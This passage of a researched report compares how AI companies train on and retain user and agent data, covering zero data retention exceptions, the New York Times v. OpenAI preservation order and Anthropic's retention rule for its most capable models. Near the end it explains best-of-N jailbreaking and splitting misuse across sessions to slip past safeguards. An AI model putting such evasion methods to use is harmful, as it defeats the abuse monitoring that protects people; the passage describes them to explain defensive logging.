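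The evidence that Meta trains on Muse data is second-hand. Walsh (2026) writes in *Meta's Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* that Meta trains on conversations and agent activity by default. Walsh is plainly hostile to the product, but the claim fits Meta's practice with its chatbot. GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) describes a setting for whether conversations can help improve Meta's models. This setting is separate from the choice of what Muse may read and from the approval of a purchase or an email, so someone could approve every action individually and still contribute all of those conversations to training. If Walsh is right that Meta also trains on agent activity, users would also need to find out whether the setting covers that activity or only conversations.

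### The terms side by side

The table shows the terms in the second half of 2026, except where a cell has its own date. "Default" means what happens if the subscriber never changes the setting.

| Service | Training by default | Retention | How to opt out | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code (July to August 2026) | Yes, under the privacy policy, though existing users had to choose in 2025 | Up to 5 years, de-identified, with training on. With training off, 30 days for Claude Code (May 2026) and no figure on the general page. Deleted chats go within 30 days | Privacy settings, or an Incognito chat | Flagged chats: 2 years, scores 7 years. Feedback: 5 years. Anthropic may train on both after an opt-out |
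| ChatGPT personal plans, including dots (August to December 2026) | Yes | Deleted chats and Library files go within about 30 days of deletion. Memory needs separate deletion | "Improve the model for everyone" in Data controls | Legal and safety needs can extend retention. Some connected content stays out of training |
| Muse (September to December 2026) | Yes, according to Walsh | Main copy stays on the user's virtual machine | A separate Muse setting | Data leaves the machine for inference and telemetry |

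Google's terms for its Gemini chatbot are similar. Researchers who read the policies in force in May 2025 found that Google trained on Gemini chats by default. Google also disclosed that, like Meta, it might use customers' data from its other services to train models or personalize the chatbot. Both companies therefore have much more data to draw on than Anthropic does. Their terms are also harder to find, because each company has a general privacy policy for its whole business and puts many of its AI rules in supplementary documents, such as Google's Gemini Apps Privacy Hub.

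Barrett (2026) reported in September that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations unless the user objects (*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*).

### Why the companies want the data

Anthropic gave two main reasons in 2025. It said real conversations would make its systems for detecting scams and abuse more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats, and would help later models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. Both reasons are believable. Coding sessions are probably especially valuable because they record whether a command worked and how the user corrected a mistake, which text from the web rarely does.

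*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on competition. Developers have already collected most of the English text they can get from the web, and more sites now block their crawlers. Some developers pay publishers for access to their material. Data from a company's own customers is another source, and competitors can't copy it. King and colleagues worry that this gives companies a reason to collect more data than a service needs.

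The companies also argue that training on this material does little harm to privacy. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that models learn general patterns and do not store text like a database. The company uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI says that it removes personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". Subscribers cannot test these filters on their own data. Agent sessions are also hard to filter, because a tax return can identify someone by employer, income and address history even after the name is removed.

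Safety is the usual reason for keeping data, as distinct from training on it. It explains Operator's 90-day retention period and Anthropic's two-year period for flagged chats. It explains less well why Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for five years, for which the company also cites model development.

### Two studies of the policy texts

King and colleagues at Stanford University studied what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tell their users about training. By some estimates, these six American developers have nearly 90 per cent of the American chatbot market. The team started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other documents. They then opened a new account with each chatbot and collected what a user would see while signing up or looking through the settings. They coded the texts by hand, using categories from California's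 consumer privacy law and parts of the EU's data protection law, along with some new ones for language models.

All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not, and some kept chats indefinitely. The training data could include uploaded files and sensitive details such as health and biometric information. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats and on customer data from their other products.

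The repeated "appeared" is deliberate because the team studied what companies had written. The results can't show whether a company breaks its own policy or collects less than the policy allows. The result for Anthropic also needs care, because its policy in May 2025 still ruled out training by default. The finding fits the terms Anthropic announced that August, which the team may have taken into account, since the paper cites figures from that month.

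The finding most relevant to subscribers may be that the rules are scattered. OpenAI's terms for chat data were spread over at least six documents, and the six companies' policies often lacked essential information. Conflicts like the one between Anthropic's connector page and its privacy policy can arise when a company explains one practice in several places.

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tracked changes in AI providers' privacy policies in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to recover 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. For Google and Meta, they used AI-specific documents instead of the general policies, which cover much besides AI. A program compared the sentences in each version with those in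 the next and found 3,463 edits. Two of the researchers then sorted the edits by subject, agreeing on about 93 per cent of them before discussion.

The policies were about 54 per cent longer than those for traditional software, required college-level reading ability and were often vague. Most edits added text, and edits were concentrated in the sections on what the company itself collects and those for particular countries or groups of users. Companies changed their policies mainly because of new products and regulatory action, though they often responded to regulators after a delay. Some replaced references to specific laws with broader phrases. Tao and colleagues also found clauses that providers seemed to have copied from one another and adapted.

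The study also found 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025, and 13 of Anthropic's between February 2023 and May 2025. Each company averaged a new version every two to three months, which suggests how often a careful subscriber would have to check. Anthropic now publishes a dated list of changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which shows seven revisions from December 2024 to July 2026, several of them minor.

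A list like this is useful but doesn't replace a comparison of the texts. In its summary for July 2026, Anthropic told users that it had "added details" about multi-step tasks and connected apps, and that its commitments had not changed. ConductAtlas's comparison shows a new sentence that makes data from a connected service part of the user's Inputs. The January version already mentioned connected apps in its definition of Inputs, so the new sentence may only clarify an existing rule. The list doesn't mention that the retention page, a separate document, no longer gives its 30-day figure for people who refuse training.

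## OpenAI's API: what zero data retention covers and leaves out

OpenAI's API lets other software use its models. An agent such as OpenClaw can connect to it with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer's account. API customers get better terms than ChatGPT subscribers: OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default, and some can get zero data retention (ZDR). *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), an OpenAI announcement from August, gives one exception to ZDR in a footnote. OpenAI's technical documentation lists several more, and an agent can trigger them without its user noticing.

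### The default and two stricter settings

By default, OpenAI can keep one copy of a request in its 30-day abuse-monitoring log and another in application state. The Responses API, which Codex uses, stores each response in application state for at least 30 days unless the developer adds `store=false` to the request. This setting does not affect the abuse-monitoring log.

OpenAI's data-controls page, as of November 2026, describes two settings that affect the abuse-monitoring log. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI leaves customer content out of the log, except for images and files in rare cases, and the customer can still use features that store data. Zero data retention (ZDR) has the same effect on the log, but OpenAI's servers also treat `store` as false even if a program sets it to true, so a badly configured agent can't accidentally save responses through `store`.

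Customers must request OpenAI's approval for either setting through its sales team, accept extra requirements, and take responsibility for their users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. Once approved, they can choose a setting for the whole organization or for one project, and can switch both off for a project. A firm can therefore have ZDR while one of its agents runs in a project without it.

Both settings cover only "customer content", which is part of what OpenAI records about a request. OpenAI treats the results of its safety classifiers as metadata derived from the content, and it doesn't promise to discard them. OpenAI said in its August announcement that automated systems already check each ZDR request individually and report the type of activity they find. It probably keeps some record that a request looked suspicious, even when it discards the text.

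OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models from an individual customer after giving written notice. It then keeps some content under other arrangements. It is developing a system called Private Safety Processing to look for misuse across several requests without ending ZDR.

### One letter and the exceptions

Suppose an accounting firm has ZDR and its agent is working on the tax letter from the earlier example. If the agent sends the letter as text in an ordinary Responses request, OpenAI should keep no log of the text and no saved response. The result is different if the agent handles the letter in other ways.

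| How the agent handles the letter | What may remain under ZDR | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the text in an ordinary request | An encrypted cache computed from the text | Up to 24 hours |
| Runs the request in background mode | Response data on OpenAI's disks | About 10 minutes |
| Adds the text to a stored conversation | The conversation | Until the customer deletes it |
| Uploads the letter as a stored file | The file | Until the customer deletes it or it expires |
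| Works through the Agents API | The session | Until the customer deletes it |
| Sends a scan that OpenAI flags as possible child abuse material | The image, for human review | No stated limit |
| Passes the letter to an outside tool server | Whatever the server's operator keeps | Set by the operator |

OpenAI excludes stored conversations, files and agent sessions from zero data retention because these features are designed to store content. The exclusion of the Agents API may matter most for personal agents. Through this API, OpenAI runs the Codex harness for the developer and saves the session so that the agent can resume work later. Developers can run the agent's commands on their own machines, but the API remains ineligible for zero data retention.

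Background mode lets a slow request continue without an open connection. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Background mode* warned that using the feature "breaks ZDR guarantees", because OpenAI stored response data for about ten minutes so that the program could collect it. By November, OpenAI had removed the warning. Background requests from ZDR projects now run with `store=false`, which the June version did not allow, but OpenAI still stores the data on disk for about ten minutes. Customers who read only the later version might not realize that OpenAI had recently considered this storage incompatible with ZDR.

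The prefix cache, which OpenAI calls the prompt cache, is a harder case. For each token a model reads, it calculates key-value tensors, large sets of numbers that it uses to relate later words to earlier ones. OpenAI stresses that its cache contains these tensors and not the tokens. But the model can continue a conversation from the tensors without rereading the original text, so they carry much of the text's information.

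An undated OpenAI guide, *Prompt Caching 101*, described caching as eligible for ZDR because "no data is stored during the process," but the current documentation classifies the encrypted tensors as application state. On some older models, ZDR customers get a shorter, in-memory cache by default, which usually lasts five to ten minutes after its last use and at most an hour. GPT-5.5 does not accept the in-memory setting. On GPT-5.6 and later models, customers can set a minimum cache lifetime but not a maximum.

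Developers can avoid the cache on these newer models by switching to explicit mode and marking nothing for caching, but this is expensive. At OpenAI's usual rates, writing a token to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.1 times. The tax example uses 244,000 tokens, of which 41,000 are distinct. With ideal caching, they would cost as much as about 72,000 ordinary input tokens (41,000 × 1.25 + 203,000 × 0.1). Without caching, they would cost about 3.4 times as much.

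Even under zero data retention, OpenAI scans image and file inputs for child sexual abuse material and keeps flagged images for human review. US law requires the company to report apparent cases. The scan also covers screenshots an agent sends while operating a computer, so if the classifier wrongly flagged a family photo on the screen, an OpenAI reviewer could see it.

### Anthropic's commercial version

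Anthropic also requires customers to request ZDR through its sales team and turns it on separately for each organization. It promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest" after returning the answer. ZDR covers the Messages API, Anthropic's basic interface for sending text to Claude, and Claude Code when a business uses it with a commercial API key. It doesn't cover consumer subscriptions, Claude for Excel, the website where developers test prompts, or the chat interfaces for Team and Enterprise customers. Claude Code on Enterprise does have a separate ZDR offer.

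As with OpenAI, ZDR eligibility depends largely on where the agent's work takes place. Anthropic's tools for running commands, operating a browser and saving memories are eligible because the customer's software carries out the actions and stores the results. Anthropic's hosted code-execution tool may keep data for up to 30 days, batch job data is kept for 29 days, and uploaded files remain until the customer deletes them or they expire. Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts, keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. Developers who want an agent to stay within ZDR therefore have good reason to run the harness locally and use only the basic API.

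Anthropic lets ZDR customers use ineligible features and describes doing so as "a choice to step outside your ZDR arrangement" for that data. But a developer may make that choice by adding a tool, without the knowledge of the person whose letter Anthropic then stores. Anthropic already blocks most ineligible features for customers on its arrangement for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and returns an error that names the feature. A similar error for ZDR customers would prevent many accidental disclosures.

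Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag the session, even under zero data retention (ZDR). It also keeps the classifier results for ZDR traffic. A ZDR customer's protection therefore depends partly on how often the classifiers make mistakes. Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, are excluded from ZDR unless the company expressly authorizes an exception.

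### Reaching the same model through another company

A cloud company that hosts a model can offer quite different terms from the model's developer. On Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running other companies' models, the customer chooses a retention mode. According to AWS's *Data retention*, in `none` mode AWS writes no prompts or outputs to durable storage and shares none with the model's developer. If a model requires retention, Bedrock rejects the request. It also rejects `store=true` and doesn't offer background mode. This is a better design than Anthropic's because a mistake produces an error instead of a stored copy.

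Retention still depends on the model. AWS doesn't retain prompts or outputs for Claude Opus 4.8 in any mode. For most OpenAI models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can request full ZDR. The mode also applies only in the region where the customer set it, so an agent that switches regions could fall back to the model's default.

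These terms can change quickly. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they shared their inference data with Anthropic. AWS now keeps that data and does not share it.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers in its Foundry service and states that prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. Foundry also offers Claude, but Anthropic remains the data processor for it, so which company receives a user's letter depends on the model. Microsoft's abuse monitoring may select samples of suspicious traffic from the OpenAI models, and authorized employees can read flagged content. Only "managed" customers, generally those with a Microsoft account team, may apply to turn off the storage and human review of this content, and automated checks continue even when both are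 off.

Google Cloud customers have to configure several settings to get zero data retention. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* tells them to set `store=false` in its Interactions API, where the default is true. Google also saves some cached data to disk for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns this off. If an agent uses Google Search to support its answers, Google keeps search queries derived from the prompt for up to three days, and customers can't turn this off. Google may also log prompts to detect abuse, except for customers with a Master Agreement. For customers on its standard terms, it may keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days, and employees may read them.

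Google and OpenAI count different things as zero data retention (ZDR). Google advises customers who can't allow data at rest to turn off its disk cache, while OpenAI allows an encrypted cache to remain on its machines under ZDR. The router service OpenRouter does not count in-memory caches as retention. LiveKit, which supplies voice agents, says in a blog post that ZDR "is not a certification or a standard test." Customers who compare two ZDR offers need to read both lists of exceptions.

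With a router, users also have to check what its own ZDR setting does. With ZDR on, OpenRouter sends requests only to providers it classes as suitable. For individual accounts, these include by default a category called Safety Retention, in which providers may store prompts to prevent abuse, even if they haven't flagged the request. Enterprise accounts exclude this category by default, and individuals can exclude it by selecting "ZDR only".

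OpenRouter offers individuals some advantages. It has negotiated stricter terms with some providers than they normally offer, and if it can't establish a provider's policy, it assumes that the provider both keeps the data and trains on it. But its zero data retention (ZDR) setting doesn't cover outside tools such as web search. Customers can also connect their own provider accounts and declare that those accounts have ZDR, which OpenRouter doesn't check.

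A harness maker may have its own ZDR agreements with inference providers. The coding tool Cursor has such agreements, but they don't apply when users connect their own API keys. Those users' requests still pass through Cursor's servers, where Cursor assembles the final prompt, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. The code editor Zed also has ZDR agreements for most of the models it hosts, but the provider's terms apply when users supply their own keys.

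The name of a software setting can also mislead people. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has a setting called `zdrEnabled` that stops OpenAI from saving responses, but LangChain warns that it does not turn on ZDR in the customer's OpenAI account.

### What an ordinary API key provides

Someone who opens an OpenAI account with a credit card and connects a personal agent usually doesn't have zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI hasn't approved the account for it. Setting `store=false` is still worthwhile, but it doesn't remove the copy in the abuse-monitoring log. OpenAI shows a Data Retention tab only to approved customers, so anyone without the tab can assume ZDR is off.

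Retention is less clear with an ordinary Anthropic key. Anthropic states that it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for models with compulsory retention, but in the same documentation it calls 30-day retention the "standard" setting for a workspace. Until Anthropic explains how both statements can be true, users would be safer to assume that their content is kept for 30 days.

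Providers probably restrict ZDR because old logs help them investigate misuse, and they are more willing to go without those logs for customers they have vetted. This leaves individuals with the least protection, even though their mail and tax records may be as sensitive as a company's files. However, an individual can use Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock without retention, or choose a strict ZDR route in OpenRouter. Mistral offers ZDR to eligible organizations that pay as they go (*Zero data retention*).

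### Contracts, settings and audits

A contract is the main evidence that a customer has ZDR. Anthropic tells customers who are unsure to check their contract or ask their account representative. The agreement can also have legal effects beyond the two companies, as when a court exempted ZDR traffic from an order requiring OpenAI to preserve deleted chats. But a customer would most likely learn of a breach only through a leak, a lawsuit or an admission like xAI's.

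Customers can check settings themselves. Microsoft shows `ContentLogging: false` in an account's technical details only when it has turned off storage for abuse monitoring. AWS reports which retention mode applies to a model and whether it came from the account or the project. Some settings also have visible effects. For example, Anthropic's API rejects requests to Claude Fable 5 from customers with ZDR, with a message that the model requires retention. The rejection confirms that Anthropic has recorded the customer's setting and checks it before accepting a request, but it doesn't show whether another Anthropic system kept a copy of an accepted request.

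Customers could also request an old response from the API. If it comes back, the provider has kept it, but an error doesn't prove that the data was deleted. AWS warns that with `store=false`, some models may still retain data for safety review in a form that the customer can't retrieve. On OpenAI's forum, a developer's post titled *Background* reports that responses created in background mode with `store=true` returned a "not found" error after about 20 minutes, although ordinary responses with the same setting were still available. The developer could not tell whether this was a bug, and the error doesn't show whether OpenAI had deleted the data or only stopped serving it.

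An outside auditor can see more, and OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists a SOC 2 Type 2 examination of its API and business products. For a SOC 2 report, a format designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against published criteria. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. OpenAI added all of these except processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers only how the controls were designed as of one date, while for a Type 2 report the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year.

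One of the confidentiality criteria is that the company disposes of confidential information as it has promised. To test this, an auditor might read the deletion policy, interview engineers, inspect storage settings and check records of sample deletion jobs. This evidence is useful because the auditor has seen systems that customers can't. But auditors test controls and samples, and don't normally search every server and backup for copies that shouldn't exist. They also examine the system as the company describes it, so they could miss a log that the company left out. The report also can't be used to confirm what happened to a letter that an agent sent this morning.

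Companies usually give SOC 2 reports only to customers and prospective customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so an individual may struggle to get one, and a researcher who does generally can't publish it. OpenAI's other credentials provide less detail. Its ISO certificates concern how it manages security, privacy and AI. Its "STAR Level 1" listing with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is a self-assessment, according to the badge on OpenAI's page.

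A business that obtains the SOC 2 report should look for the auditor's tests of retention and deletion and any recorded failures. It should also check whether those tests covered ZDR accounts, since a successful test of the ordinary 30-day deletion process wouldn't show that OpenAI had kept ZDR content out of its logs.

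## The New York Times v. OpenAI: a court order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI promises to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations and ordinary API logs within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. For more than four months in 2025, an order from a federal judge in New York required OpenAI to keep chats its users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit that almost none of those users were involved in. Lawyers call this a legal hold, meaning a company must suspend its normal deletion because the data may matter in a case.

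The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They say that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces those articles for people who haven't paid for them. The second claim made users' chat records relevant to the case.

### Why the judge issued the order

The publishers first asked the court to make OpenAI keep all chats in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pre-trial disputes in the case for District Judge Sidney Stein, refused, but she asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted, and what legal reason prevented it from doing so. By May she still had no clear answer, and the publishers had filed a new letter suggesting that many chats had been deleted. On 13 May, in a two-page *Order* (Wang, 2025), she directed OpenAI to "preserve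 and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider on 15 May, and she refused the next day. Her second *Order* (2025) repeats a hypothetical from the January hearing, in which someone finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such people delete their chats more often than others do, the remaining chats will understate the copying, and a larger sample of them won't correct the error.

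In its objection of 3 June 2025, OpenAI argued that this was speculation. It said that it already kept tens of billions of chats and that the publishers had no evidence that anyone had deleted a chat to hide copying. OpenAI also said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 per cent of the data would be irrelevant to their claims. That leaves at most 60,000 relevant chats in every billion. OpenAI weighed this small benefit against the interests of people who had discussed illnesses, relationships and business plans believing they could delete the record. It also complained that it had told the Times about its deletion practices in February 2024 and heard no objection for ten months. The publishers reply that they had reminded OpenAI of its duty to preserve chats that January.

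Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The publishers' argument about sampling was stronger than OpenAI's, at least for ChatGPT, because the number of surviving chats doesn't show what the deleted ones contained. Wang also ordered a test that compared the surviving chats with the deleted ones. The publishers describe the result in a later brief, but the passage is redacted in the public version. OpenAI's argument was much stronger for the API, because API logs expire on a schedule and customers can't delete individual ones, so nobody could have selectively deleted incriminating logs. Wang nevertheless kept the API under the order.

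### Which products the order covered

OpenAI listed the affected products in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

| Product | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team, now called Business | Yes |
| API without zero data retention | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |
| API with zero data retention (ZDR) | No |

Under the order, OpenAI preserved the text of both prompts and answers, though the term "output logs" suggests only answers. For an agent, the prompts were more revealing than the answers because they include the files and emails it has read.

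Enterprise and ZDR data were exempt for different reasons. Enterprise chats are stored on servers for as long as the customer's administrators choose. They were exempt because Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May that her order excluded them, and OpenAI has told the court that it does not legally control those logs. Another judge could decide differently. ZDR traffic was exempt, as OpenAI put it, "because it is not stored". Wang's order covered data that OpenAI would otherwise delete, and did not require the company to start recording requests it had never kept.

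One user tried to join the case to object, but Wang refused on procedural grounds. Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that she tried to reassure users at the May hearing, saying that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever". OpenAI said it kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

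The developer Willison (2025) thought the order put OpenAI at a serious disadvantage with paying API customers, who might move to a provider whose retention terms no court had overridden. He also pointed out that OpenAI's resistance to the order was hard to reconcile with the popular belief that it wanted to keep everything.

### How the duty ended

The two sides agreed on terms for ending the hold, and the court approved them on 9 October 2025 in a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended as of 26 September. It still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts associated with nearly 90 listed domains, most of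 them small news sites, wherever the user was.

OpenAI says the data it still stores dates from April to September 2025. The range starts a month before the order, probably because chats deleted in April were still in their 30-day deletion period when the order arrived. The table shows what this would mean for an agent that used an ordinary API key, if OpenAI followed the order and its own 30-day schedule.

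| Date and place of the session | Normal deletion date | What happened to the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025, Chicago | 1 May 2025 | Deleted before the order |
| 25 April 2025, Chicago | 25 May 2025 | Preserved, with no end date |
| 1 July 2025, Chicago | 31 July 2025 | Preserved, with no end date |
| 1 July 2025, London | 31 July 2025 | Preserved, then released from the hold |
| 10 October 2025, Chicago | 9 November 2025 | Deleted as normal |

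OpenAI made the same promise for all five sessions. Its terms had always allowed it to keep data when legally required, so it didn't break them by keeping the second and third logs. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a running account of the case, did not mention any deletion of the preserved data.

### The dispute over 20 million chats

The publishers also asked to read a sample of chats much older than the deleted ones. These chats were in OpenAI's normal long-term storage and dated from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample could therefore include chats from people who had never deleted anything and assumed nobody else would be interested in their chat history.

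OpenAI says the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion chats. By the summer of 2025 they were asking for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The Decoder reported that OpenAI warned that logs often ran to more than 5,000 words and could contain addresses or passwords. The publishers accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only chats that matched the publishers' articles. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed.

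In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected that this would expose highly personal conversations of people with no connection to the case. The sample did not include Business, Enterprise, Edu or API customers. In a letter the same day, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) called the privacy concern a "pretext" for withholding evidence. Others thought OpenAI had created the problem itself. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data", University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

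Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but he found that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had recorded. This was because the users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. He also found that OpenAI had cited no law requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence. His reasoning makes a company's retention policy part of the legal argument for disclosure, because the chats were easier to obtain when OpenAI kept them routinely.

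By then, OpenAI had handed over a version of the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per chat, on 15 December 2025. Wang called it "unusable", and in January OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions. The court pushed for less redaction because the redactions had removed evidence along with personal details. People whose chats were in the sample cannot find out which details the lawyers could read, though OpenAI says access controls limit what the lawyers can copy or print.

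On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

### What the lawsuit revealed

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence. The motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) is one side's account, but it draws on sworn testimony and OpenAI's statements in court, which subscribers would otherwise never see. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were attacking routine practice in a hard-fought case, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). No ruling on the motion had been reported by late November.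 The main question, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful, was also undecided as of 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

The motion gives some idea of how OpenAI stores chats. New logs go into searchable "30-day tables", and OpenAI then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. OpenAI keeps even data marked for deletion for 30 days, which its lawyer said lets it "go back". Shortly after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples in the complaint as part of its legal defense, so it has used those logs for more than safety.

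OpenAI also turned out to have a second set of copies. By June 2023, it had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations and removed personal details from them for an internal project that tested how often its models reproduced publishers' text. A user who deleted a chat in 2024 would have had no reason to suspect that a research copy might exist. If OpenAI had removed the link to the user's account, it might not have been able to find that copy to delete it.

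The publishers' main complaint is that OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs and billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had asked it not to save. OpenAI has told the court that it can't restore deleted data. This dispute is some of the best available evidence that OpenAI's deletion works, and better evidence than a privacy policy, because OpenAI had a strong legal reason to find the chats if they still existed and the publishers had lawyers and technical experts looking for them. However, it covers past deletions in general and can't confirm what happened to any one chat.

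The publishers also allege that OpenAI continued deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They say it deleted more than a million of the 20 million chats chosen for the sample and replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. If the publishers are right, OpenAI was deleting some chats while telling users that a court had forced it to keep them. Users could not have detected either this or a failure to delete.

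### An agent session under a legal hold

Suppose the tax task from the first section ran in Chicago on 1 July 2025, through an ordinary OpenAI API key. If OpenAI logged each request in full, its logs would contain the tax letter six times and the accountant's emails four times. All of these copies would have been due for deletion by the end of July, but the hold would have preserved them. Deleting the emails from the user's mailbox that evening would not have affected OpenAI's copies.

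An accountant who has never used OpenAI's services is in a weaker position than the client who runs the agent, because the accountant has no reason to look for the company's notices about the hold. The exception for European requests depends on where the request came from, so it would not help an accountant in Munich whose client ran the agent in Chicago.

Stein's reason for giving users' privacy less weight also applies poorly to the accountant, who chose to write to a client, whose software then passed the message to OpenAI. Stein didn't need to consider this situation because he was ruling on ChatGPT conversations in a sample that excluded the API, but a court that receives a request for agent logs will have to consider it.

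A provider's normal retention period determines how far back a legal hold can reach. If a provider deletes logs after 30 days, an order can reach back about a month. If it keeps training data for five years, as Anthropic does for subscribers who allow training, an order could reach back that far. If a user never clears their chat history, an order could cover all of it.

With ZDR, the tax task would have left no request log for OpenAI to preserve, but a court could still order the company to keep any copy stored under one of ZDR's exceptions, such as an uploaded file.

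## Claude Fable 5: mandatory 30-day retention and the move to customer-held logs

The New York court order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because OpenAI had no logs of their requests to preserve. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering that protection for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers using these models had to let Anthropic store their prompts and answers for 30 days, even if they had a ZDR agreement. Anthropic said it could not detect some serious misuse without a record of past requests.

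Many business customers objected. By early September, Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced a system in which the customer stores the record and the provider's software searches it for signs of misuse. Both companies say this is compatible with the privacy of ZDR. If the systems work as described, they keep the provider's staff from seeing the content, but the customer still has to store it and the provider's software still reads it.

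### The rule of 9 June

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic gives Mythos only to approved partners and sells Fable generally, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It classes both as Covered Models, its category for models that are much more capable than earlier ones and more dangerous if misused. On 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of each, so customers who wait for a newer Fable are unlikely to avoid the 30-day retention rule. All other Claude models stay under their existing terms.

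The retention rule applies on every platform that offers the models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google when customers use Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform. Anthropic handles the data when customers use Anthropic's own platform.

On Anthropic's platform, customers turn on retention for a whole workspace (a division of an organization's account), not for a single model. ZDR isn't available in any workspace that can reach a Covered Model. So a firm that turns on retention to let its agent use Fable for difficult work probably also gives up ZDR for the routine requests the agent sends to older models from the same workspace. The firm could avoid this by using separate workspaces. On Microsoft's Foundry, it would need a separate Azure subscription.

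By default, no Anthropic staff can read the content the company stores. If its automated systems flag a conversation as potentially harmful, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the content after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible organizations can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access, while everyone else has to trust Anthropic's own log.

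An earlier version of *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also referred customers to a technical white paper on the privacy controls and the threats to retained data. The later version doesn't mention the paper.

### What a provider can miss without old requests

Anthropic's simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each version independently has a one in 200 chance of succeeding, 300 attempts have a 78 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰).

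Larger operations, such as espionage or data extortion, can involve many sessions and accounts. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question alone could come from someone defending the company.

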